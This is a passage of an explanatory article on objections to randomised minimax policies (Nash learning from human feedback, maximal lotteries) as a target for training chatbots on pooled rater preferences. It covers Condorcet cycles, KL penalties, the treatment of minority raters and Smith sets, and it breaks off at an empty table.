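# Objections to randomised minimax policies as the target of chatbot alignment

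## What is a policy that no alternative beats, and why was it proposed for chatbots?

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to continue text. Its developers then train it further on human judgements, mostly comparisons in which a rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters often disagree, so a developer who trains one model on everybody's comparisons has to combine them somehow. One family of training methods does this using ideas from voting theory and game theory. It aims for a model whose responses, averaged over all raters, do not lose to those of any other model. Such a model may have to choose at random between different answers to the same question. People who work on these methods disagree about whether this is a good target, even for a developer who could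 hit it exactly.

In the theory, a chatbot is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. As a special case, a policy can assign a probability of one to a single response. A policy that spreads its probability over several responses is a mixed policy.

### From comparisons to scores

For two responses to the same prompt, y and z, the *pooled preference* P(y beats z) is the share of all raters who prefer y to z, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen rater does. Most of the methods surveyed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) use only pooled preferences as input. Pooled preferences don't record who was in the minority, whether the same people were in the minority on the last prompt, or how much they minded.

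Standard RLHF compresses the pooled preferences further, into a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a single score r. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

If two responses have equal scores, each is expected to win half of their comparisons. A response that leads by one point is expected to win 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points 88%. The first round of training fits the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. A second round then makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

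When raters hold different values, there may be no set of scores that reproduces their pooled preferences, but the fitting procedure still returns scores. As Halpern and colleagues explain, if comparisons are unlimited and every response has its own score, free to take any value, the fitted scores rank the responses by *Borda score*, which is a response's average win rate against the responses it was compared with. (It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the voting rule in the 18th century.) The reason is that, at the best fit, the average win rate that the formula predicts for y must equal y's real average, because otherwise a small change in r(y) would improve the fit. The predicted average always rises with r(y), so a response with a higher real average must have a higher score.

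Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use an example with five people and three colours to show why relying on a reward model might trouble someone. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red has 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model ranks red highest, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, which nobody likes best, blue wins by three to two.

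Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard the result as a breach of majority rule, though one can also defend it. Red is the first or second choice of all five people, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable compromises over responses that a narrow majority backs. The influence of green is harder to defend. The comparison responses in a chatbot's training data are whatever some earlier model happened to produce, and a different batch can reverse the ranking of two responses even when no rater has changed their mind about them.

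The Borda result also describes an ideal case. Real reward models share their parameters across all prompts and responses. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that such a model can score one response above another that every rater prefers.

### A cycle among consistent people

Now suppose there are three equally sized groups of raters. The first ranks y1 over y2 over y3, the second ranks y2 over y3 over y1, and the third ranks y3 over y1 over y2. Every rater is consistent, yet two thirds of them (the first and third groups) prefer y1 to y2, two thirds (the first and second) prefer y2 to y3, and two thirds (the second and third) prefer y3 to y1. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet. No response is a *Condorcet winner*, meaning one that a majority prefers to each of the others.

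A single score for each response cannot represent this pattern, because r(y1) would have to be above r(y2), r(y2) above r(y3), and r(y3) above r(y1). The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split for each pair, but the actual split is two to one.

A small change in the population also breaks the tie. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) show this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* with a similar cycle among three types of people. A policy that maximises the reward always gives y1 if one type is slightly rarer than the others, and always gives y2 if that type is slightly more common. They propose a target whose probabilities in this example change only as much as the population does. When one type falls from a third to 30% of people, the target moves from equal thirds to 35%, 35% and 30%.

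### The minimax policy

Their proposal drops the score and works with the pooled preferences directly. For two policies π and π′, the *win rate* P(π beats π′) is the probability that a random rater prefers a response drawn from π to a response drawn from π′. The *minimax policy* is a solution of

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

Each candidate policy π has a worst result, which is its result against the rival π′ that does best against it. A minimax policy is a candidate whose worst result is the least bad.

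A policy that no alternative beats always exists, by the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Suppose two players each submit a policy, and each player's payoff is their policy's win rate against the other's. The theorem applies because there are finitely many responses up to some maximum length and the players may mix them. It implies that the outcome under best play does not depend on which player reveals a policy first. Let v be the win rate that the first player can secure. The game is symmetric, so the second player can also secure v, which holds the first player to 1 − v. By the theorem, v = 1 − v, so v is one half. No policy can guarantee more than that, because a rival can always copy it, and two copies split the comparisons evenly.

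In the three-group cycle, the solution is to give each response with probability one third. Against a rival that always gives y1, this policy ties when it gives y1, wins with one third of raters when it gives y2, and wins with two thirds when it gives y3. The average is one half, and by symmetry the same holds against y2 and y3. To avoid losing to y1, a policy must give y3 at least as much probability as y2. To avoid losing to y2, it must give y1 at least as much as y3, and to avoid losing to y3, it must give y2 at least as much as y1. Only equal thirds satisfy all three conditions.

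Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that the solution is a single outcome exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, so the policy mixes outcomes only when majority preferences form a cycle. In the colour example, it always picks blue, even though two people rank blue last.

So the new target and the old one often favour the same response. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the response with the highest score is also a Condorcet winner, and both methods select it. Munos and colleagues argue that reward maximisation can go wrong even then, when training cannot produce a policy that always gives the best response. Suppose one policy gives a brilliant answer (score 10) a tenth of the time and a mediocre one (score −1) otherwise, while another always gives an answer with score 0. The first policy has the higher average score, 0.1, but raters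 would prefer its response in only about 34% of comparisons.

### What the guarantee covers

Munos and colleagues describe their target as a policy that "consistently generates responses preferred over those generated by any competing policy". This is stronger than their own definition, which counts a win rate of one half or more as a win. In the three-group cycle, the uniform policy ties with every possible rival and beats none, so it is more accurate to describe the target as a policy that no alternative beats.

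The guarantee holds for each individual prompt if the policy reaches the target exactly and can treat each prompt separately. If the policy lost on one prompt, a rival policy could match it on every other prompt, answer that one better, and so beat it overall.

The theorem's guarantee holds only on average across raters. Suppose the uniform policy is compared with one that always gives y1. Counting ties as half, raters in the first group, whose favourite is y1, prefer the uniform policy's response one sixth of the time. The figure is five sixths in the second group, who like y1 least, and one half in the third, so the average is one half. The guarantee also doesn't cover individual draws. Whichever of the three responses is drawn, two thirds of the raters would have preferred one specific alternative to it.

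### How the idea reached language models

The idea is much older than chatbots. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, credit Kreweras with a 1965 version that counts only which side has the majority in each pairing, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 90% one. In 1984, Peter Fishburn proposed the version that uses the size of the majority, and social choice theorists call its solutions *maximal lotteries*. Several others rediscovered one version or the other. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) discussed maximal lotteries as a way to rank AI agents against one another.

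Machine learning researchers arrived at the same object while studying "dueling bandits". In this problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks two actions, learns only which one won, and must use these results to find good actions. Earlier work mostly assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) considered that assumption strong and often unrealistic, and replaced the Condorcet winner with the *von Neumann winner*, "a randomized policy that beats or ties every other policy".

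Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, applied the von Neumann winner to learning from human feedback. They showed that finding it amounts to finding an equilibrium between two copies of the original task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) names them as the first to study this form of the learning problem, though Wang and colleagues note that the target in a 2022 paper by Chen and co-authors is equivalent.

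Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, then turned the idea into a training method for language models. They named it Nash learning from human feedback, after the Nash equilibrium of the two-policy game. They train a *preference model* instead of a reward model. This is a network that reads two responses together and estimates the pooled preference between them. Unlike a score, it can represent a cycle. With ideal data, it also does not depend on which responses served as comparisons, because its output for a pair concerns only that pair. With finite data, some dependence remains because the estimates are better where there are more comparisons, but Munos and colleagues expect this dependence to be much weaker than for a reward model.

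In each small step of training, the current policy produces a response, an opponent policy produces another, and the reward is the preference model's estimated probability that the first beats the second. The methods differ mainly in the choice of opponent. Munos and colleagues use a blend of the current policy and an older, fixed one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the blend as adjustable, ranging from self-play, where the opponent is the current policy, to play against the fixed policy alone.

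In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) set each round's policy against the previous round's. A small preference model judges the responses, with no person in the loop. The equilibrium of such a game is a policy that no rival beats according to the preference model, though people might still prefer a rival.

### The version that developers train

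Practical methods add a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy* μ, the model as it stood before preference training. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π, μ): the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y)/μ(y). It is zero when the two policies are the same. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The preference model may be accurate only for responses like those the reference policy produces, and a developer may want to stay close to a model already known to be safe. The payoff becomes

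P(π beats π′) − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π′, μ),

where τ sets the price of distance and each side pays for its own. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium.

Rearranging the formula shows that, under this payoff, the equilibrium policy still wins at least half the time against any rival that is no further from the reference than it is. A rival that is further away may beat it, but by a margin of at most τ times the extra distance.

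The penalty also adds randomness unrelated to cycles. At the equilibrium, the probability of each response is proportional to μ(y)·e^(w(y)/τ), where w(y) is the win rate of y against the equilibrium policy. Suppose 60% of raters prefer y to z, and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. Without a penalty, the minimax policy always gives y. With τ at 0.1 it gives y about 73% of the time, and with τ at 0.01 more than 99.99%. The 27% that z receives when τ is 0.1 comes from the reference policy and does not measure the 40% of raters who prefer z. Variety in a trained model's answers is therefore not enough alone to show that the variety reflects disagreement among raters.

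### The axiomatic case

Supporters can also appeal to theorems about how any reasonable method of combining preferences should behave. Brandl and colleagues start from two requirements. *Population-consistency* requires that if two separate electorates would each choose a certain lottery, their combined electorate must choose it too. *Composition-consistency* applies when an option b is split into two near-identical variants that every voter ranks next to each other. The probability of every other option must stay the same, and the variants must share b's probability in the proportions they would receive if they were the only options.

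Both requirements make sense for a chatbot. A developer who collects comparisons from two pools of raters would not want merging the data to overturn a result on which both pools agree. And an answer that can be worded in a thousand ways should not get a thousand times the weight. Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule that names winners without assigning them probabilities can meet both requirements. Among rules that do assign probabilities and satisfy a few mild conditions, such as continuity, only the one that returns the maximal lotteries meets both.

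It is less clear how much this proves about language models. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of possible options, and Brandl and Brandt show that other rules can also qualify when the supply is finite. That gap seems minor, since they report that part of the result still holds approximately and the number of possible responses is enormous. A more serious gap is that the protection against duplicates covers only variants that every rater ranks side by side, while raters notice the small differences in tone or length between real paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding an approximate duplicate can change a maximal lottery, however close the duplicate is.

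*Random dictatorship*, which picks a voter at random and selects that voter's favourite option, comes close to qualifying. It satisfies population-consistency and leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged when b splits into variants, but it does not divide b's probability between the variants in the prescribed proportions. Brandl and colleagues offer a second characterisation that replaces the clause about proportions with a requirement to choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. So the axioms exclude random dictatorship either through a fairly technical condition on duplicates or by assuming majority rule. Someone who doubts that 60% of raters should settle every response will find little in either to change their mind.

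A separate argument starts from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about rules that turn individual rankings into a collective one. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, then one person dictates the result. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), by Brandl and Brandt, attributes the problem to the requirement that the collective ranking contain no cycles. Once lotteries count as outcomes, a best one exists without that requirement, provided that preferences over lotteries are continuous and convex (roughly, a small change to a lottery does not reverse a strict preference, and a mixture of two lotteries that are both better than a third is also better than the third). Maura-Rivero and colleagues rely on this work when they recommend maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic rule that keeps Arrow's main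 requirements. The conclusion applies to that setting and does not refute Arrow's theorem in its original one.

Critics of the minimax target can accept this mathematics. They object that the target can give a minority nothing on every prompt where a majority agrees, that the mixture it produces when majority preferences form a cycle need not protect the people one would expect, and that it ignores how strongly anyone cares. They also worry about how small errors in the preference model affect it, and about whether a person's answer should be chosen at random. Some would rather protect each group of raters separately, or have the model reproduce the spread of opinion.

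## When does the minimax policy override a minority?

The minimax policy ignores a minority completely whenever some response is a Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, assuming that no two responses split the raters exactly in half. Under that assumption, the policy always gives the same response if and only if a Condorcet winner exists, and that response is the winner.

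Suppose first that a policy that always gives y\* is minimax. It wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival, including one that always gives some other response y. So at least half of raters prefer y\* to y, and because there are no ties, more than half do. This is true for every other response y, so y\* is a Condorcet winner.

Suppose that y\* is a Condorcet winner. A policy that always gives y\* splits the comparisons evenly when its rival also gives y\*, and wins most of them when its rival gives anything else. No rival can beat it, so it is minimax. Any other policy gives responses besides y\* with some probability q above zero. Against a rival that always gives y\*, it ties with probability 1 − q and otherwise gives a response that most raters like less, so its win rate is below one half and it is not minimax.

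This argument depends only on which response most raters prefer in each comparison, so the size of the majority doesn't matter. A cycle among the losing responses doesn't matter either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three of four responses form a cycle. The fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of raters, and the minimax policy always gives that response.

### A bare majority is enough

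Suppose there are only two responses, 60% of raters prefer y to z, and a policy gives y with probability p. Against a rival that always gives y, its win rate is

0.5p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.1p.

The win rate reaches one half only when p is 1, so the policy never gives z to the 40% who prefer it. With a 51/49 split, the win rate is 0.49 + 0.01p, and p must again be 1. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same point for an arbitrarily slim majority in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*.

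In the 51/49 case, the minimax policy denies 49% of raters their preferred response for very little gain. A policy that gave y 51% of the time and z 49% of the time would still win 49.5% of its comparisons against a rival that always gives y, which is half a percentage point short of even.

Kim and colleagues also propose a proportionality requirement with stronger and weaker forms. In the weakest form, any response that some raters rank first must have a probability of at least a small fraction of those raters' share of the population. The fraction can be tiny and can differ between populations, so this form only requires that no group's favourite gets probability zero. They prove that maximal lotteries fail even this requirement.

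### How often is there a Condorcet winner?

Liu and colleagues expect Condorcet winners to be rare for language models. They conclude that the minimax policy will usually mix several responses and so preserve minority preferences, though a mixture need not include a given minority's favourite. In their model, each rater independently builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next response with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights stay within fixed bounds. For a fixed number of raters, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three raters, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, and with many raters, roughly as one over the number of responses.

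The same model gives the opposite result if the number of responses is fixed and the number of raters grows. The chance that a rater prefers y to z is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. As more raters join, a majority will therefore come to prefer the response with the greater weight in each pair, and the response with the greatest weight becomes a Condorcet winner. Pooled preferences are supposed to describe everybody, usually a large population, so this case seems closer to the situation the minimax target is meant for. Liu and colleagues' case fits a small panel facing a vast number of possible responses.

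Real disagreement also tends to have more structure than independent random rankings. If the responses to a political question lie on a line from left to right, and each rater prefers responses closer to their own position, the median rater's favourite is a Condorcet winner, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. A response that more than half of raters rank first is also a Condorcet winner, whatever the other raters prefer. Liu and colleagues extend their result to populations in which some raters have arbitrary preferences, but more than half must still rank responses randomly, as their model describes. The result therefore doesn't cover a cohesive majority, the case a minority has most reason to worry about.

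With few responses, winners are common even without such structure. Liu and colleagues simulated the possible ways of dividing a population among the six rankings of three responses, and only about 6% of them produced a cycle. In each of the others, the minimax policy would always give the same response.

### Three raters against two

The minimax policy can give a minority its last choice. In the colour example of Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three people rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. The minimax policy always chooses blue, which the two like least. A reward model picks red instead, because red wins 7 of the five people's pairwise comparisons and blue wins 6.

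Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that the majority's favourite loses and that the result depends on green. Green affects the result because all five people prefer red to it, while only three prefer blue to it. If the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same model, red scores higher than blue only when green makes up more than a fifth of that model's responses.

The case for red starts from the fact that two people dislike blue enough to rank it last, which is why blue does badly against green. If they had ranked it second, blue would have 8 wins and red 7, and the reward model would also rank blue highest. So in this example the reward model ranks red above the majority's favourite only when the minority ranks that favourite last. The minimax policy gives blue in both cases.

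That sensitivity rewards exaggeration. Two people who honestly rank blue second could get red from the reward model by claiming to rank blue last. They would gain nothing by doing this under the minimax policy, because three people rank blue first whatever the other two report.

Which answer seems better depends on what the colours stand for. Suppose the prompt asks how to vote in a referendum. Blue argues for one side, red sets out the case for both, and green declines to answer. Three raters support blue's side and two oppose it. Red looks like the better response from a chatbot that both camps use. Now suppose the prompt is a medical question. Blue is a clear and correct answer, red is a vague one, and green is a refusal. Two raters wrongly believe blue is false. The rankings are the same, but now blue is clearly the better response.

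Each side has support in the literature. Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism that the Borda rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. Liu and colleagues think that suppressing minority preferences matters most when a prompt asks for opinions rather than facts. But the pooled preferences are identical in the referendum and medical cases, so any method that uses only pooled preferences must treat them alike.

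### Reward models override minorities too

Reward models don't generally protect minorities, though the colour example might suggest they do. If 60% of raters prefer y to z and there are no other responses, the best-fitting scores put y about 0.41 points ahead, and a policy that maximises the score always gives y. Kim and colleagues show that reward maximisation, like the minimax policy, fails even the weakest form of their proportionality requirement.

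Common practice can also remove the compromise in the colour example. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers collect several judgements of each pair of responses, keep only the majority's verdict, and fit the reward model to those verdicts. A reward model fitted this way ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. Blue wins two, red one and green none, so the model also favours blue.

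The objection that the minimax policy overrides minorities is therefore mostly an objection to majority rule. Both methods apply majority rule in the simplest cases, and the minimax policy applies it more consistently.

### Does the KL penalty save the minority?

In practice, developers train the version with a KL penalty, which preserves the minority's response, z, in the narrow sense that the trained policy will sometimes give z if the reference policy does. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the penalised equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly those responses that the reference policy might give.

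How often it gives z is another matter. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out the equations that define the penalised equilibrium, and with two responses they are easy to solve. Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer y to z, and that the equilibrium policy gives y with probability p. The win rate of y against this policy is 0.5p + 0.6(1 − p), and the win rate of z is 0.4p + 0.5(1 − p). The difference is 0.1 whatever p is. At the equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(win rate/τ), so

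π(y)/π(z) = (μ(y)/μ(z)) · e^(0.1/τ).

For other splits, the 0.1 becomes the majority's share minus one half. The table shows how often the trained policy gives z, the minority's response, for different splits and reference policies.

| Raters preferring y / z | Reference policy gives z | Trained policy gives z, τ = 0.1 | Trained policy gives z, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 50% | 26.9% | 0.005% |
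| 51 / 49 | 50% | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| 60 / 40 | 90% | 76.8% | 0.04% |
| 60 / 40 | 10% | 3.9% | 0.0005% |

The same 40% of raters may get their preferred response three quarters of the time or almost never. Much of the difference comes from the reference policy, whose tendencies date from before preference training. Liu and colleagues say the penalty for departing from that policy is typically small in practice, and analyse the case where it shrinks to zero.

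A developer could try to choose τ so that each answer's share roughly matches its support among raters. With an even reference policy and τ at 0.25, the trained policy gives z 40% of the time if raters split 60/40 in favour of y. But with the same τ, it would still give z 12% of the time if every rater preferred y, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a view that many people hold from a mistake that nobody wants.

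Protecting minorities isn't the usual reason for having a penalty, either. Munos and colleagues and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) both justify it mainly on the grounds that the preference model is accurate only within a limited range. By that reasoning, a developer with a better preference model could use a smaller penalty, which would make the minority's response even rarer.

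Reward training with a penalty works similarly, except that the exponent contains the difference in scores. With an even reference policy, a 60/40 split and τ at 0.1, the trained policy gives z less than 2% of the time. This figure can't be fairly compared with the 27% in the table, because scores and win rates are on different scales and a developer would tune τ separately for each method. But it shows that the penalty is no more dependable a safeguard in reward training.

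### The democratic defence

The most direct defence of the minimax policy is that when two groups want different responses, majority rule disappoints the fewest people. With a 60/40 split, 60% of raters get the response they prefer. If the policy drew the majority's response y 60% of the time and the minority's response z 40% of the time, a random rater would get their preferred response only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

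Majority rule also gives every rater an equal vote. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, it is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. But his theorem covers only rules that pick an option or declare a tie. A chatbot can also choose between responses at random, and doing so in proportion to their support treats voters and options alike too. So equality alone doesn't settle whether to follow the majority or choose in proportion to support.

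Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim more than this defence needs. They cite the view that a Condorcet winner is a consensus choice, and say that a method which always selects it will best reflect the population's interests. But "consensus" doesn't fit blue well in their own example, because two people in five like it least.

The defence is much stronger if the minority changes from prompt to prompt. In an example with 100 prompts, each splits the raters 60/40, and every rater has an independent 60% chance of being in the majority each time. Under the minimax policy, a rater can expect to get the response they prefer on about 60 prompts, and almost everyone will get it on between 45 and 75. A proportional draw would give each of them about 52. Nearly everyone does better under the minimax policy, including most of the people who lose on any particular prompt.

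If the raters for the same 100 prompts instead form two fixed groups, the larger group gets the response it prefers every time and the smaller group never does. The pooled preferences are 60/40 on every prompt in both cases, so the minimax policy is the same. The argument that everyone sometimes wins therefore depends on whether the minority changes from prompt to prompt, which the method does not take into account. To check this, a developer would need to know which raters were in the minority on each prompt.

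Many real cases would lie between these two extremes. If every split is 60/40 and a rater is in the majority on a fraction f of the prompts, the minimax policy gives them their preferred response on that same fraction, while a proportional draw gives it to them on a fraction 0.4 + 0.2f. The minimax policy is better for the rater exactly when f is above one half, so people who are usually in the minority would be better off with the draw.

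If a developer tried to fix this by having the model take turns between the groups, the policy would no longer be minimax. Suppose the model sided with the smaller group on 40 of the 100 prompts and with the larger group on the other 60. Against a rival that always sides with the larger group, it would tie on those 60 prompts and win only 40% of comparisons on the rest, for an overall win rate of 46%. The smaller group can't bargain for a better deal either, because raters judge one pair of responses at a time. They can't trade support as a minority in a legislature can, by giving way on one bill in return for votes on another that it cares about more.

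Defenders can answer that not every group that keeps losing is being treated unfairly. If 40% of raters share a false belief about vaccines, a model that gave their preferred answer 40% of the time would be misleading people. This is a good reply for factual questions if the majority is right, but it doesn't help when the groups disagree only about values.

Another reply is that the prompt can carry information about the user. A request for dinner ideas that mentions being vegan is a different prompt from one that doesn't. Even if few raters are vegan, most could still agree on which response suits that user. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call for methods that take more account of context. Context would help only to the extent that raters judge by what suits the user rather than by their own tastes, and it wouldn't help users who don't mention the relevant fact.

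Another gap in the appeal to equal votes is that only raters get a vote. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that the data must come from a representative sample of the population. Suppose a group makes up 55% of a chatbot's users but only 45% of its raters. If a prompt has two possible responses, and the group prefers one while everyone else prefers the other, the minimax policy would always give the response that most users like less.

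## When the policy does mix responses, whom does the mixture protect?

Liu and colleagues expect the minimax policy to preserve minority preferences because they think Condorcet winners will be rare. But that rarity depends on small panels of raters, and a mixture can leave out a large minority altogether.

### Why a small panel rarely has a Condorcet winner

The result assumes the Luce model, in which each rater independently builds a ranking from the top down, using the same set of weights as every other rater. Response i has weight λᵢ.

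Suppose there are m raters (at least three) and n responses, and every weight lies between two fixed positive bounds. As n grows with m fixed, Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a Condorcet winner is of the order

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. The exponent is −1/2 for three raters, −2/3 for five and −0.98 for 99. For an even number of raters it is −1.

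A rough argument for three equally weighted raters shows where the exponent comes from. A response y is the Condorcet winner only if no rival ranks above it on two of the three lists. If two raters each place k responses above y, about k²/n responses will be above y on both lists by chance, so y is likely to win only if k is at most about √n. The chance that one rater places y that high is about 1/√n, and the chance that all three do is about n^(−3/2). Adding this up over all n responses gives a probability of about n × n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2) that a winner exists. A more careful calculation gives about 2.8/√n, so three raters have a Condorcet winner among 10,000 responses only about 3% of the time.

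Liu and colleagues find it surprising that this still happens when one response is a strong favourite. Suppose the favourite has weight 99 and every other response has weight 1, so a rater prefers the favourite to any given rival with probability 99%. The probability that at least two raters on a panel of three prefer a given rival is about 0.03%, so among 10,000 rivals, about three will beat the favourite on average. With 101 raters, the probability that a given rival wins a majority is about 10^(−73), and it would take something like 10^73 rivals to have the same effect.

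Liu and colleagues defend the order of their limits by saying that the number of raters is finite in practice, while the number of possible responses can be infinite. But most possible strings of text are nonsense. Fixed bounds on the weights imply that a rater always has some minimum chance of ranking any given nonsense string above the best answer. If raters would never prefer nonsense to a good answer, only the serious candidates matter, and there are far fewer of them.

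### The same model with a large panel

The rarity of winners disappears if the weights are unequal and the panel is large enough, because the response with the greatest weight then wins every majority. Liu and colleagues show that a Luce ranking is equivalent to a race in which each response arrives at an independent random time, exponentially distributed with rate λᵢ. The share of a large population that prefers i to j is the chance that i arrives first, which is

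λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with r = log λ. In a large population, a reward model can therefore represent the model's pooled preferences. These preferences contain no cycles, so all the cycles in the model come from sampling a limited number of raters.

A small case confirms this, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for y1, y2 and y3. Adding up the probabilities of the relevant rankings shows that 60% of the population prefers y1 to y2, 67% y2 to y3, and 75% y1 to y3. These match 3/5, 2/3 and 3/4 from the formula, and there is no cycle. A panel of three raters still produces a cycle once in 30 tries, and a panel of 101 does so less than 0.03% of the time.

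The number of raters needed grows slowly with the number of responses. Suppose at least 55% of the population prefers the top response to each rival. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a panel of m raters fails to prefer it to a given rival is at most e^(−0.005m). With a million rivals, about 3,700 raters are enough to make the top response the panel's Condorcet winner with 99% probability. With a trillion rivals, about 6,400 are enough.

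The exception is a population in which the responses have exactly equal weights. Every comparison then splits the population in half, so chance decides each majority, however large the panel is. For three responses, the probability of a cycle rises from 5.6% with three raters to about 8.8% with very many. Responses with nearly equal weights behave similarly until the panel is large enough to tell them apart.

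This kind of mixing is hard to describe as protecting a minority, because every rater in the model draws a ranking from the same distribution and no group of raters has a shared outlook. The mixture depends on which raters were chosen by chance, so another panel of the same size could produce a different one. Cycles that persist in a large population need a different source, such as the three groups with cyclic rankings in the equal-thirds example. How often real populations resemble that example is an empirical question.

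### How often do cycles occur in practice?

Elections provide some evidence. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who found a cycle in a poll of Danish voters about their preferred prime minister. Adrian van Deemen's 2014 review of the empirical literature counted 25 cases of Condorcet's paradox in 265 elections, or about 9%. That is probably an overestimate, because researchers have more reason to write about an election with a cycle than one without. But elections have few candidates, and more options create more opportunities for a cycle.

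There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. A dataset with two responses per prompt cannot show a cycle. To find one, researchers would need at least three responses to the same prompt and enough raters for every pair. Three responses are enough because Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. If y1 beats y2 and y2 beats y3 in a longer cycle, then either y3 beats y1, which completes a cycle of three, or y1 beats y3, and removing y2 leaves a shorter cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier evidence that human preferences can be intransitive, meaning that they form cycles, but notes the lack of a curated dataset of such preferences.

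Most measurements of intransitivity concern language models that developers use as judges in place of people. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports an intransitivity rate of 0.020 for comparison labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o on Nectar, a dataset of chatbot responses. GPT-4o was more consistent than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Letting judges reason in writing before they compared pairs directly made their choices more accurate but also more intransitive. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looks for loops in judges' preferences among three chatbots answering the same instruction, with some trios close in quality and others far apart.

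Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, come closest to measuring what matters for the minimax policy, because they count prompts with no Condorcet winner as well as those with cycles. They generated several responses to each of 100 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model and had another model, Qwen3-14B, compare them using a prompt-specific checklist. To reduce noise, they averaged five verdicts for each comparison and both orders of presentation. They still found frequent cycles and missing winners when there were enough responses per prompt. Asking the judge about each checklist item separately made both less common but did not eliminate them.

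Cycles become more common with more responses partly because there are more trios that could form one. Ten responses contain 120 trios. If each trio had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 70% of prompts would contain at least one. A cycle among weak responses doesn't affect the policy, so Zhang and colleagues report missing winners separately.

These cycles come from a single judge. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to inconsistency on a single criterion and to the merging of several criteria into one verdict, neither of which involves disagreement between people. A minimax policy trained on such a judge would mix responses, but the mixture would not protect any group of raters.

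### Which responses can be in the mixture?

Even if the cycle is real and reflects the views of different groups, the minimax policy gives probability only to responses in the *Smith set*, the smallest set whose members each beat every response outside it by majority. Liu and colleagues prove this assuming that no comparison is an exact tie.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, give a short proof of a more general version. Take a policy that sometimes gives a response from outside the Smith set. Its rival gives only responses from inside the set, in the same proportions as the policy does. When the policy's response comes from inside the set, the two sides are drawing from the same distribution, so they tie on average. When it comes from outside, a majority prefers the rival's response. Overall the policy wins less than half the time, so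 it is not minimax. (If the policy never gives a response from the set, any response in the set will serve as the rival.)

A mixture must also contain at least three responses if no two different responses tie. Suppose it contained only y and z, and a majority preferred y. A rival that always gave y would tie when the policy gave y and win when the policy gave z, so the policy would lose overall.

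A response can have a lot of support and still be outside the Smith set. Suppose 49% of raters rank w first and the other 51% rank it last. Within each camp, raters divide equally among the three cyclic orders of y1, y2 and y3. Each of these three responses beats w by 51% to 49%, and they beat one another in a cycle by two to one. The minimax policy gives y1, y2 and y3 a third of the time each and never gives w, even though each of them is the first choice of only 17% of raters. The policy looks diverse, but the supporters of w lose just as they would in a vote between two options.

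Belonging to the Smith set does not guarantee a response a place in the mixture either. Liu and colleagues show that if majorities fall at random and there are many responses, the set will probably include all of them, which they think could preserve preferences for each one. But in one of their examples, all four responses belong to the set and the only minimax policy leaves one out. Three equal groups with the following rankings produce the pooled preferences in that example.

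| Share of raters | Ranking, best to worst | How often the policy gives their favourite |
|---|---|---|
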